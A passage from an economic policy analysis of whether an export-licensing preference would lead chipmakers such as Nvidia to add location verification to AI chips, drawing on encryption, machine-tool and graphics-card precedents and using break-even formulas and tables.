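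This arrangement left foreign users with weaker security, and software still supported the weak keys after the export rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use old export-grade keys, which had become easy to break.

### The 2016 rule on encrypted data

BIS later eased its export rules for companies that encrypt technical data. Sending controlled technical data abroad, such as a chip design, can count as an export and require a license. Since September 2016, BIS has not counted it as an export if the data are unclassified and stay encrypted from sender to recipient. The companies that carry or store the data must not have the key, and the encryption must be at least as effective as a federal standard. Nobody may deliberately store the data in an arms-embargoed country or Russia. Giving someone the key can still require a license.

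*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* presents the rule as a successful precedent. Burga reports that consultants advised companies to meet the standard and that every major American cloud provider now offers compliant services. Some advertise their compliance. The State Department later added a similar exemption to its arms-export rules.

This is good evidence that companies used the exemption, but weak evidence that they changed their products to get it. Burga gives no adoption figures, and cloud customers already wanted encryption to protect against hackers. The rule may still have encouraged providers to choose a particular standard. Unlike the 1996 offer, it rewarded companies only once they met the standard, and exporters could check for themselves whether they qualified.

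### Relocation detectors in machine tools

Japan's treatment of machine tools is a closer precedent for AI chips because it concerns the location of hardware. Some machine tools cut metal precisely enough to be useful for making nuclear weapons, so exporters need a license for them. A relocation detector locks the machine if someone moves it, and the owner must get a code from the manufacturer to start it again. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns users that excessive vibration can also stop the machine.

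Manufacturers began fitting detectors before doing so brought them any licensing benefit. In 2007 Japan's trade ministry, METI, praised companies that had started. Mazak, a large Japanese manufacturer, put detectors in all its new machines, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. The president of its American company acknowledged that some buyers might be reluctant but said that fitting the detectors was the right thing to do.

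The first benefit was a small exemption from the consent rules. Buyers of controlled machines normally had to promise to get consent before moving them. In its notice on these rules, *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について（お知らせ）* (2009), METI dropped that duty for machines with detectors if they stayed in the same country with the same owner and user. The manufacturer had to guarantee that the detector would register a move even to another floor of the same building. The manufacturer also had to control the restart code and consult the exporter before giving it out.

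In March 2014, METI went further with its rules for stock sales, in which exporters send machines to foreign dealers before they have a final customer. It began allowing stock sales to China and India if the machines had detectors. But it also began requiring detectors for stock sales to places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, where dealers could previously stock machines without them.

In *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), CISTEC, a Japanese export-control center, asked METI to exempt seven Asian destinations from the tightened rules. Companies had told CISTEC that detectors made small lathes too expensive to compete. Companies without local service networks also had to send staff from Japan to enter the codes. CISTEC argued that METI should punish dealers who broke their promises instead of burdening honest ones.

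In 2021, manufacturers were still asking for better rewards for using relocation detectors. In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望*, the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC asked METI not to treat an unauthorized move as a violation if the detector had locked the machine. Exporters would send photographs of the machine, its serial number and the locked display as proof. The two groups acknowledged that machine tools accounted for most broken end-user promises.

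METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) gave machine tools with relocation detectors a clear licensing preference by making them eligible for a bulk license for export to certain countries. One bulk license can cover many shipments, so exporters do not have to apply for each sale.

Large manufacturers had been using detectors for years by then, so the bulk license cannot be why they adopted them. The earlier benefits may have encouraged other manufacturers to adopt them too, but Mazak's decision and METI's praise in 2007 suggest that manufacturers wanted to keep their machines from reaching forbidden users. The Japanese case is better evidence that companies can sell location-controlled hardware than that they will build it to get a licensing preference.

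One current system also protects machines in transit, when a delay-based check cannot work. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a GPS device that the company fits to all its machines. An employee registers the intended site, then visits it and confirms that the location matches before unlocking the machine. If someone diverts the machine on the way, it stays locked. An AI chip that could not run at full speed until it had answered a landmark server would likewise be less useful to smugglers who diverted it, although it would need a secure lock as well as a location check.

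### How AI chips differ

A location check is much less intrusive for a buyer than key recovery was. Key recovery could expose the contents of a company's messages and files, while a location check reveals only which chip replied to a landmark server and how quickly.

Buyers might still worry that the government would later ask for more. The Congressional Research Service notes that in September 1997, less than a year after the KMI exception began, FBI Director Louis Freeh raised the possibility of requiring key recovery in products made in or imported into the United States. BIS could reduce this worry by defining exactly what a qualifying chip must report.

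Demand for the feature also varied between the precedents. The government wanted key recovery, but most buyers did not. Cloud customers wanted encryption for their own protection, while machine-tool buyers had to accept detectors to get a Mazak or DMG MORI machine. Location verification offers most AI chip buyers little direct benefit, but a Malaysian company waiting for a license might accept it willingly, as Rudometkin said of his own customers.

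Foreign substitutes are a smaller problem for AI chips than they were for encryption. Encryption software was hard to contain even under BXA's own rule, which controlled exports of source code on a disk but not in a printed book. A programmer abroad could type the printed code back in. BXA argued in 1997 that American encryption was generally superior and that claims of widespread foreign alternatives were inaccurate. Even if it was right, a foreign company could write a competing product without a factory. A Malaysian company cannot copy an H100 without one, though it might buy Chinese chips or rent computing power elsewhere.

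The history of the baseline rules is less encouraging for chips. BXA weakened its incentive for key recovery by loosening the rules for products without it, while Japan kept licensing machine tools as it added benefits for detectors. BIS's record on AI chips looks more like BXA's, since BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. A chipmaker that needs years to design a new security feature would have to believe that the November 2026 requirements will last. Adding location verification through firmware, if its existing chips can support it, would be less risky because the chipmaker could use the preference sooner and would lose less if BIS changed the rules again.

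## How large the burden must be for a preference to work

A licensing preference gives a chipmaker a reason to add location verification only if easier exports earn it more than the feature costs. Only about 900 extra sales a year would cover the cost of the technology. The bigger risk is losing buyers who dislike the feature. The gain from easier exports shrinks when chips are scarce or few buyers need a license.

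### The break-even test

A preference can bring the maker sales that officials would otherwise have blocked, faster deliveries and fewer applications. The maker has to pay for the verification system, and it loses the profit on any sales that the feature drives away. Over a year, it comes out ahead if:

r × N × e × m + k × N + A > F + b × M × e × m

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
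| N | Chips ordered by buyers who need a license | 100,000 (assumed) |
| M | Chips sold with the feature | 100,000 to 1 million (assumed) |
| r | Share of N that ordinary licensing would block and the preference would let through | Varies |
| e | Share of lost sales that the maker cannot replace with another buyer | 1 if chips are plentiful, near 0 in a severe shortage |
| m | The maker's margin on one chip | $15,000 (assumed) |
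| k | What the maker earns per chip from a shorter wait | $0 to $820 |
| A | Savings on applications | Close to zero |
| F | Development, landmark servers and support | $13.5 million |
| b | Share of sales lost because buyers dislike the feature | Unknown |

The savings on application paperwork hardly matter. A license exception saves about 25 minutes of form-filling per application. At an assumed $100 an hour, avoiding a thousand applications would save about $41,000 in staff time, which is less than the margin on three chips.

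Leaving out A and dividing both sides by N × e × m gives the share of licensed sales that the preference has to rescue:

r > F ÷ (N × e × m) + b × M ÷ N − k ÷ (e × m)

The first term is the cost of the technology spread over the licensed sales. The second is the cost of lost buyers, which grows if the maker puts the feature on many chips that never needed a license. The last term lowers the threshold if the maker earns something from faster delivery. (The formula slightly overstates the gain, because it credits blocked orders with a shorter wait as well.)

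Blocked sales include those that the buyer never applied for because it expected a refusal. But they should include only sales that would otherwise have happened, and these are easy to overestimate. In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought the company could sell up to $5 billion of H20 chips to China in the coming quarter if geopolitical problems eased (Fortune, 2025). The government had already agreed to license the chip. In November, Kress reported that large orders had "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025).

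### The cost of the technology and the cost of lost buyers

The value of F, $13.5 million, is the most that Avellar and Grunewald estimate the system would cost in its first year. At a margin of $15,000 per chip, the maker would recover it by selling 900 extra chips. The Malaysian company's order for 1,024 chips would be enough if BIS would otherwise have refused it. Each additional $1.5 million a year for support staff would raise the number of extra chips needed by 100.

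The margin is an assumption, and probably a low one. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which would be $18,700 on a $25,000 chip. That figure covers everything the company sells and doesn't subtract the cost of research or sales staff. Epoch AI gives the H100's 2022 price as $34,000, which at Nvidia's reported margin lowers the break-even point to about 530 chips. IAPS's lower cost estimate, under $1 million, brings it below 70 even at the assumed margin of $15,000 a chip. None of these changes affects the conclusion. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, or about $13.5 million every 15 minutes.

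Losing buyers would cost a maker far more than the technology itself. If it exports a million governed chips a year and loses 1% of those sales because of the feature, it forgoes 10,000 sales and $150 million of margin, 11 times the cost of the technology. A million chips a year is plausible for Nvidia, since Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, roughly half of them Nvidia's. The maker would also lose $150 million if it kept every customer but had to discount each chip by $150, or 0.6% of a $25,000 price, to get buyers to accept the feature.

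### How many buyers would object

No source cited here measures what share of buyers would refuse a governed chip or what discount they would want. This is the most important gap in the calculation, because the answer at 0.1% is completely different from the answer at 5%.

Neither side of the public debate puts a number on its claims, at least as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* presents them. It reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, says tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive", and that the Software & Information Industry Association has similar worries. The Action Fund replies that verification would increase exports, because the government could then safely allow more sales to trusted partners.

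There is some evidence of distrust in China, where The Decoder reports that the country's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about whether its products contained backdoors, which Nvidia denies. But China is a poor place to measure aversion to location verification, because its government has other reasons to discourage American chips, which a Malaysian bank might not share. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that Beijing sometimes approved foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of domestic ones.

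By contrast, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence offers some evidence that buyers would accept location checks, since it had reached more than 100,000 GPUs by the time Nvidia said it would require some customers to use it. But customers who chose the software also got a free tool for monitoring their chips' health, so their choice doesn't show that they would accept location checks alone. The new requirement could provide better evidence if Nvidia published foreign neoclouds' orders from before and after it took effect. Even then, a chip shortage would hide some of their aversion, because buyers with no other source would accept a feature they disliked.

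Some of the buyers most averse to location verification are smugglers, and on sales to them the chip maker's interest conflicts with the government's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, or 233,000 a year. At a margin of $15,000 each, those chips earn the maker about $3.5 billion a year. If verification stopped a tenth of those sales and the maker found no other buyers, it would lose about $350 million a year. The policy would be working as intended, but a company deciding whether to volunteer would still bear that loss. A voluntary preference would put fewer of these sales at risk than a requirement would, because smugglers could keep buying chips without verification in countries where they need no license.

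### The share of buyers who need licenses

If the maker puts the feature only on chips for buyers who need a license, M equals N and the preference has to save few sales. With 100,000 such chips, no buyers who object to the feature, and no gain from faster licensing, it has to prevent the loss of 0.9% of licensed sales. If 1% of buyers object, that figure rises to 1.9%.

The threshold rises quickly if every exported chip has the feature, because the maker then risks losing buyers who gain nothing from the preference. The table shows what share of licensed sales the preference must keep from being lost if the maker exports a million governed chips a year, has plenty of chips to sell and earns nothing from faster delivery.

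| Sales lost to aversion | 500,000 chips need a license | 100,000 chips need a license | 50,000 chips need a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 50.9% | Impossible |

In the last cell, the maker would lose money even if BIS blocked every licensed sale and the preference rescued them all.

The left-hand column matches the rough estimate that half of the computing power outside the United States and China is in places where ordinary buyers need licenses. The share that needs a license is probably lower, because American companies are exempt in five of those countries. Fortune reported that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-center revenue that Nvidia billed to Singapore in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia ships most of those goods elsewhere, so the figure doesn't describe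 data centers in Singapore, but it shows that many seemingly foreign sales have American buyers.

In a more recent filing, Nvidia reported that customers headquartered outside the United States provided 38% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Three-quarters of that came from Taiwan. This doesn't settle the question, because the figure counts direct customers, many of which build servers for someone else, and the end customer could be an American company that needs no license.

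### What a shorter wait is worth

Suppose a buyer pays $25,000 for a chip and writes it off over five years, or 1,825 days. If licensing delays the chip by 60 days and it becomes obsolete on the same date anyway, the buyer loses 60 days of its useful life:

$25,000 × 60 ÷ 1,825 = about $820

This is about 3% of the price. Both the 60 days and the five years are assumptions, and the rental market in late 2026 suggests a delay could cost more. In Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Nvidia's November earnings call, Kress said customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its launch. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a chip that sits in a warehouse for 60 days loses $2,880 in rent, before electricity and other running costs. A buyer that has already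 leased a building and reserved power would lose more.

Most of this loss falls on the buyer, so the maker gains only if it can charge more for faster delivery or win an order from a slower rival. Nvidia may not try to charge more, because according to the same transcript, its policy is to charge all customers the same price and give scarce chips first to those whose buildings and financing are ready. A buyer still waiting for a license might lose its place in that queue, which would give it another reason to want governed chips, but Nvidia would sell the same number of chips either way.

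### When speed is enough and when it is not

A hypothetical maker sells 100,000 chips a year to buyers who need licenses. BIS approves nearly all of the licenses, but only after 60 days. The maker adds location verification to those chips alone, and 1% of the buyers object. The system costs $13.5 million and the lost sales cost $15 million, for a total of $28.5 million, or $285 per chip.

A preference that removed the wait would save the buyers $82 million. The maker would break even if it captured about 35% of that, for example through a surcharge of about $285 per chip. If it had a close competitor, it could instead keep its price and win 1,900 orders by delivering two months sooner. Faster processing is enough here, even though BIS refuses almost no applicants. If more than about 4.6% of the buyers objected, faster processing would no longer be enough, even with the maker capturing the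 whole saving.

Now suppose BIS will give the preference only to chips with a secure lock that slows them down if they leave the permitted area. Developing the lock costs $300 million, which the maker spreads over three years of sales, and the landmark servers cost $12.5 million a year. Buyers are warier of a chip that can slow itself down, and 5% of them go elsewhere. All three figures for the lock are assumptions. The annual cost is then:

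$100 million + $12.5 million + $75 million = $187.5 million

Even if the maker captured the full $82 million from faster delivery, it would be about $105 million short. To close that gap, the preference would have to allow about 7,000 sales that would otherwise be blocked, or 7% of the licensed market. If the maker captured none of the value of faster delivery, the figure would be 12.5%. Faster review would not allow any of these sales, because officials could still refuse the licenses. A license exception could, but only if ordinary review blocked at least that many.

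BIS's 2% denial rate for all products in fiscal 2023 would be too low to justify the lock. The rate for AI chip exports to Malaysia or the Gulf could be much higher, especially if it included orders that buyers never placed. But BIS has so little experience with the November rule that a chipmaker could only guess at the rate.

### When chips are scarce

When a chipmaker cannot meet demand, it loses little if BIS refuses a sale, because it can sell the same chip to a U.S. data center instead. The value of e in the formula therefore falls toward zero.

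With 100,000 licensed chips and 1% aversion, a maker with plenty of stock needs the preference to save 1.9% of licensed sales. That share rises to 2.8% if the maker can resell half of the refused chips, 10% if it can resell 90% of them, and 91% if it can resell 99%. In a complete shortage, no refusal rate is high enough, and only earnings from faster delivery could pay for the feature.

The supply of AI chips in late 2026 looks much closer to scarce than plentiful. Nvidia acknowledged "certain supply constraints" in its filing for the quarter to July. In November, Kress said that every large cloud company and neocloud Nvidia served was using its Nvidia chips at full capacity. Nvidia has also stopped counting on China, a large restricted market. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-center computing products there, according to secwatch.observer's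 *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Data centers are short of more than chips, however. Nvidia warned in its July filing that a lack of land, power, buildings or capital could delay its customers' projects. If American data centers have to wait for electricity, a Malaysian company with a powered building becomes a valuable customer, and Nvidia cannot fully replace that company's order with sales to American buyers.

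Scarcity also makes it less risky to add location verification. If one buyer objects to the checks, the maker can sell the chip to another. A maker that expected a glut later might therefore introduce verification during the shortage, then benefit from easier exports once it needed more customers. Nvidia is preparing for much larger supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July, and to $390 billion by October. If those purchases exceed demand, a licensing preference will be worth more than it is now.

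### Who pays and who gains

The company that pays for verification is often not the one that applies for the license, and someone else may bear most of the delay. The table shows how the costs and gains might divide for the Malaysian company's 1,024 chips, worth $25.6 million at $25,000 each. It spreads the cost of the system over 100,000 chips and assumes a 60-day wait and 8% annual interest.

| Party | Cost | Gain |
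|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $138,000 for its verification system | $15.4 million of margin if BIS would have refused the order and the chips had no other buyer |
| Server builder | Testing the new firmware in its servers | Its profit on 128 servers, if BIS would have refused them |
| Reseller | Reports on the shipment | No application, and $337,000 less interest if it has already paid for the servers |
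| Malaysian company | Keeping the chips connected and disclosing where they are | About $842,000 of the chips' working life |
| BIS | Investigating chips that stop responding | One fewer application to review |

If BIS would have approved the order anyway, the Malaysian company gains about six times what verification costs Nvidia, while Nvidia gains almost nothing. The buyer could cover Nvidia's costs by paying $135 more per chip. But a chipmaker with a long waiting list has little reason to negotiate over $135, so Nvidia would be more likely to agree if several large customers asked than if one small customer did.

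The fixed cost is also harder on smaller chipmakers. A company that sells 5,000 chips a year to buyers who need licenses would need the preference to save 18% of those sales to pay for its own $13.5 million system, even if no buyers were averse to location verification. Nvidia, with 100,000 such chips, would need it to save 0.9%. The preference would therefore strengthen Nvidia's position further unless smaller makers shared landmark servers or IAPS's much lower cost estimate proved right.

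*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that chip owners could use location records to show that they had not diverted their chips, which would reduce the burden of compliance. The same records could expose a chipmaker to liability. If a chip sold through a reseller sent back a signed reply from Shenzhen, the maker would find it hard to plead ignorance about that reseller's next order. A cautious legal department might count this as a drawback of location verification.

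Nvidia went ahead despite these costs. It had demonstrated its location feature privately by December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). The Decoder reports that the work followed demands from American policymakers. Nvidia had no licensing preference to gain, so the break-even test omits at least one motive, the wish to avoid harsher action from Washington. That motive may now be stronger, because Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls in November 2026.

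### Why lighter licensing weakens the preference

The preference is worth only the difference between how BIS treats chips with location verification and chips without it. Anything that makes ordinary licensing easier, even a sensible reform, therefore gives chipmakers less reason to add the feature.

Suppose ordinary review blocks 10% of the 100,000 licensed chips and delays the rest by 60 days. A license exception for governed chips would then preserve $150 million of margin, and faster delivery would be worth up to $82 million more. If BIS hired enough staff to decide within ten days and refused only 1%, the two gains would shrink to $15 million and $13.7 million. Together they would barely cover the $28.5 million cost of verification with 1% aversion, and only if the maker captured all of its customers' savings.

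Honest buyers would be much better off under the faster system, but BIS would still not know where the chips were six months later. Makers have a stronger reason to add location checks when licensing is slow and unpredictable than when it is efficient. That is an awkward basis for a policy, since the government would be delaying Malaysian hospitals and banks partly to change what Nvidia builds. It could partly avoid this problem by giving scarce staff time to governed chips first, so that each improvement in speed widened their advantage before it reached other chips.

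Stricter baseline restrictions don't always make a preference more effective. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warns that broad restrictions push customers toward foreign suppliers, and buyers who have switched no longer need a preference. If BIS blocked 10% of orders for 100,000 chips, a preference could rescue 10,000 sales. If it blocked 40% but most buyers had switched suppliers and only 20,000 chips were still on order, a preference could rescue 8,000. The most useful baseline is strict enough to make buyers want governed chips, but not so strict that they give up on American chips before governed ones are on sale.

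### Whether a strict baseline can last

A maker will invest in the feature only if it expects ordinary licensing to remain burdensome when the feature is ready. That is a small risk for a firmware update that takes months, but a large one for the hardware lock, which takes three years to develop. If there is a 30% chance each year that the government relaxes the ordinary rules, they have a 34% chance of lasting through development. The maker spends the $300 million either way, so if the rules survive, it must earn back about $3 for every dollar spent on development. Without any gain from speed, the share of licensed sales that the preference must rescue rises from 12.5% to about 25%.

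The 30% is an assumption, but recent history makes it look generous to BIS. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. The government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and assured Nvidia about three months later that it would grant them. In January 2026, BIS eased its policy on H200 sales to China, a change that Tang and Tran say sent mixed signals about US goals. Ten months later, it added five countries to the license requirement.

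Despite these reversals, Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of BIS expanding its controls on advanced computing since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". A chipmaker can therefore reasonably expect that some foreign buyers will need licenses in 2030, but it cannot be confident that Malaysian buyers will.

A burdensome baseline also encourages companies to lobby against it. Morrison Foerster says BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and American partners and allies. The firm advises companies to consider raising concerns about the November rule during the comment period. If the baseline costs a maker $150 million a year, persuading BIS to remove Malaysia from the list may look cheaper than redesigning a chip, and lobbying wouldn't deter customers.

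BIS could promise that chips it certifies now will keep their license exemption for, say, five years. This would protect a maker against losing the exemption, but not against BIS extending it to everyone else, which is how makers of key recovery products lost their advantage in the 1990s. To be useful, the promise would also have to cover chips without location verification, for example by committing BIS to keep requiring licenses for them until a fixed date. Makers might doubt either promise, because BIS can change its rules quickly and without public comment.

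The baseline would probably become easier to defend once governed chips were widely available, because an honest Malaysian buyer could avoid the wait by choosing one and fewer companies would have reason to protest. The risk is greatest before then, when every buyer bears the burden and no maker yet sells a qualifying chip. BIS could shorten this period by first accepting location checks that existing chips can perform with new firmware, and adding tougher hardware requirements only after the market for governed chips had grown.

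## Selling governed and ungoverned chips side by side

A chipmaker could build location verification into all its chips, sell governed chips only where buyers need licenses, or forgo the export licensing preference. If firmware can switch the function on and off, selling both governed and ungoverned chips will usually be most profitable. Nvidia already distinguishes between foreign and American neoclouds. It plans to require foreign ones to use its Fleet Intelligence software and has announced no such requirement for American ones.

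### Every chip, some chips or none

Suppose a maker exports a million chips a year, including 100,000 to buyers who need a license. It earns a margin of $15,000 a chip, has plenty of stock and spends $13.5 million a year on verification. Ordinary licensing would block a tenth of the sales that need a license, so a preference that allowed them would be worth $150 million a year.

Governing every chip puts all million sales at risk from aversion. Selling two lines puts only the licensed sales at risk, but the maker has to test, stock and keep track of two versions. One governed line is the better choice if:

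S > b × U × e × m

Here S is the yearly cost of keeping a second version, and U is the number of exported chips that need no license. As in the break-even test, b is the share of sales lost to aversion, e is the share of lost sales that the maker cannot replace, and m is the margin. If both arrangements would lose money, the maker sells no governed chips.

| Sales lost to aversion | Yearly cost of a second version | Profit from governing every chip | Profit from two lines | Best choice |
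|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $121.5 million | $134 million | Two lines |
| 0.1% | $200 million | $121.5 million | –$65 million | Every chip governed |
| 1% | $1 million | –$13.5 million | $120.5 million | Two lines |
| 1% | $200 million | –$13.5 million | –$78.5 million | No governed line |

The assumed costs are $1 million for a firmware switch and $200 million for a separate chip design. The table leaves out the higher cost of developing a feature in silicon. With the firmware switch, the maker would govern every chip only if it expected to lose fewer than 67 of the 900,000 unlicensed sales by doing so. With a separate design, that threshold rises to about 13,000.

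Location verification looks much more like the firmware switch, because IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost little. Nvidia also says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data, according to Transformer. But a chipmaker could also leave a software function out for customers in Frankfurt at little cost.

A shortage weakens the case for selling both kinds of chip. If the maker can replace 99% of the buyers it loses, even a $1 million switch costs more than the lost sales when fewer than 0.7% of buyers object to governed chips. The maker might then govern every chip for simplicity, although the licensing preference would also be worth less to it.

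### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia has designed some chips for a single export market since 2022. In August of that year, the US government barred it from selling the A100 and H100 to Chinese customers without a license. The company estimated the lost sales at about $400 million in one quarter, the South China Morning Post reported.

The restriction covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that a maker could get under the second limit by slowing the connection slightly, with almost no effect on real AI work. Nvidia did this with the A800 and then the H800. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes the A800 as essentially an A100 with a slower connection. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

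The A800 shows that hardware features do not always lead a chipmaker to sell a single product line. Its limit was permanent, yet Nvidia had the chip in production within about three months because it was adapting an existing design. Making two versions is expensive when they need different designs, but fairly cheap when the maker can disable something late in production. A maker could probably disable a verification circuit the same way.

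The models made for China sold well. By August 2023, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 100,000 A800s, according to Data Center Dynamics. *Report Suggests NVIDIA Prioritizing H800 GPU Production For Chinese AI Market*, by T0@st, cited a Chinese press report that put the H800's price at about $35,000, close to the H100's price elsewhere. If that report is right, Nvidia did not have to discount the slower chip, presumably because its customers could not legally buy the faster one.

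The arrangement lasted about a year. In October 2023 the Biden administration closed the gap, and Nvidia could no longer sell either chip to Chinese customers (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*). Nvidia looked for buyers elsewhere, and it offered one version of the A800 in North America (CRN, *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*).

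Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had no such second market. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia had designed it to fall just under the new limits. When the government began requiring a license in April 2025, it gave Nvidia no grace period to sell its stock, according to AllMind's transcript *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

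A governed chip would carry less of this risk, because location verification doesn't slow the chip down. If Malaysian demand collapsed, the maker could sell its governed chips in Texas, but it couldn't move spare ungoverned chips from Texas to Malaysia without licenses. A maker unsure where its orders will come from therefore has some reason to build only governed chips, or to set the firmware just before shipping.

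Nvidia sold China the H200, a chip it had not designed for that market. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries arrived in limited numbers in August 2026, and that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October, after which Nvidia stopped shipping. Those sales were about 2% of its data-center revenue. A company can give up a market that small more easily than redesign its products for it.

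### The mining-limited graphics cards

Nvidia's graphics cards of 2021 are a closer parallel to governed chips, because their restriction did not affect ordinary use. Gamers were struggling to find cards, partly because other people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded its users for running calculations. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that software for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by half. Nvidia offered miners a separate line, CMP, which had no display outputs and so was useless for gaming.

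In May 2021 Nvidia extended its limit on Ethereum mining to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labeled Lite Hash Rate. These cards would not run with older drivers that lacked the limit, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090, the top model. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021) reported that the revised RTX 3060 lost no gaming performance.

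For a time, buyers could choose between versions of the same graphics card with and without a limit on cryptocurrency mining speed. TechSpot (2021) found that in August, most limited RTX 3060 Ti cards sold on eBay for around $850, while unlimited ones cost at least $1,250. Miners had partly bypassed the limit by then, so the unlimited card mined only 43% faster for 47% more money. The dollar gap was similar for the RTX 3080, which sold for $1,400 to $1,500 with the limit and $1,800 or more without it.

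The limit was fragile. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver that removed it from some RTX 3060s, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that outsiders fully defeated the later version after about a year. In October 2022 Nvidia reportedly dropped the limit in a driver update without announcing it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) describes this as an attempt to clear unsold stock.

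This history fits the idea that scarcity makes a chipmaker more willing to restrict its products. During the shortage, Nvidia could risk losing miners as customers because gamers would buy whatever it made, and it moved most of its range to cards that limited mining. It dropped the limit once it had cards to spare, although Ethereum had also stopped rewarding miners a month earlier, so the limit no longer had much purpose. A chipmaker that governed its whole range during the AI chip shortage of 2026 might likewise return to selling both governed and ungoverned chips in a glut.

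The technical lesson applies more to locks than to location checks. A miner could defeat the limiter and get a faster card without anyone else noticing, but removing the verification firmware from an AI chip stops it from responding to the landmark server, and BIS could notice that.

### How two lines sort buyers

If governed and ungoverned chips are both on sale in the same country, BIS can learn something about buyers from which kind they choose. Suppose 100,000 chips a year go to a risky country and smugglers divert 10,000 of them. Without a licensing preference for governed chips, officials have little to distinguish that tenth from the rest. If the preference leads honest buyers to take 80,000 governed chips while smugglers avoid them, only 20,000 ungoverned chips remain, and half of those are headed for diversion.

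The general formula is:

suspect share = D ÷ (D + H × (1 – a))

D is the number of diverted chips, H is the number of chips that honest buyers order, and a is the share of those orders that are for governed chips.

| Honest orders for governed chips | Honest chips left ungoverned | Suspect share of ungoverned chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 18% |
| 89% | 10,000 | 50% |
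| 95% | 4,500 | 69% |

The effect is weak until most honest buyers have switched to governed chips. After that, it becomes very useful to an agency with few inspectors. A random inspection of 1,000 ungoverned chips would then include about 500 headed for diversion, compared with 100 before the preference took effect.

Smugglers may buy half of the ungoverned chips and still be a small share of the buyers. If five smugglers order 2,000 chips each and 50 honest companies order 200 each, only one buyer in eleven is a smuggler. Some of the honest companies will have good reasons for their choice, such as a data center with no outside connection. BIS would do best to start with the largest orders. Kondi reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. A company buying on that scale would almost certainly attract attention if it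 insisted on ungoverned chips.

Buyers don't sort themselves if the maker splits its lines strictly by country. If every chip for Malaysia is governed and every chip for Germany is ungoverned, a Malaysian buyer's order reveals nothing about its intentions.

### How diverters could respond

The sorting effect depends on smugglers avoiding governed chips, but a license exception might attract them. Officials may refuse an application to export ungoverned chips, while governed chips could ship at once under the exception. A shell company that plans to disappear has little reason to worry about missing a report two months later.

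The next table tests this with the same 100,000 chips, assuming that 4,000 of the honest buyers' governed chips also miss their first report, for example because they are in storage until electricity is available.

| What diverters buy | Suspect share of ungoverned chips | Governed chips that miss their first report | Suspect share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ungoverned chips | 50% of 20,000 | 4,000 | None |
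| Half of each | 33% of 15,000 | 9,000 | 56% |
| Only governed chips | None of 10,000 | 14,000 | 71% |

In the last row, BIS would devote its licensing effort to 10,000 chips all going to honest buyers, while the smugglers' orders shipped without review. It would still get a good list of suspects, but only after the chips had shipped. The first kind of sorting can stop a shipment, whereas the second mostly helps BIS investigate the seller. Governed chips would be less attractive to smugglers if the location check came with a lock, or if exporters lost the preference when their customers' chips went missing.

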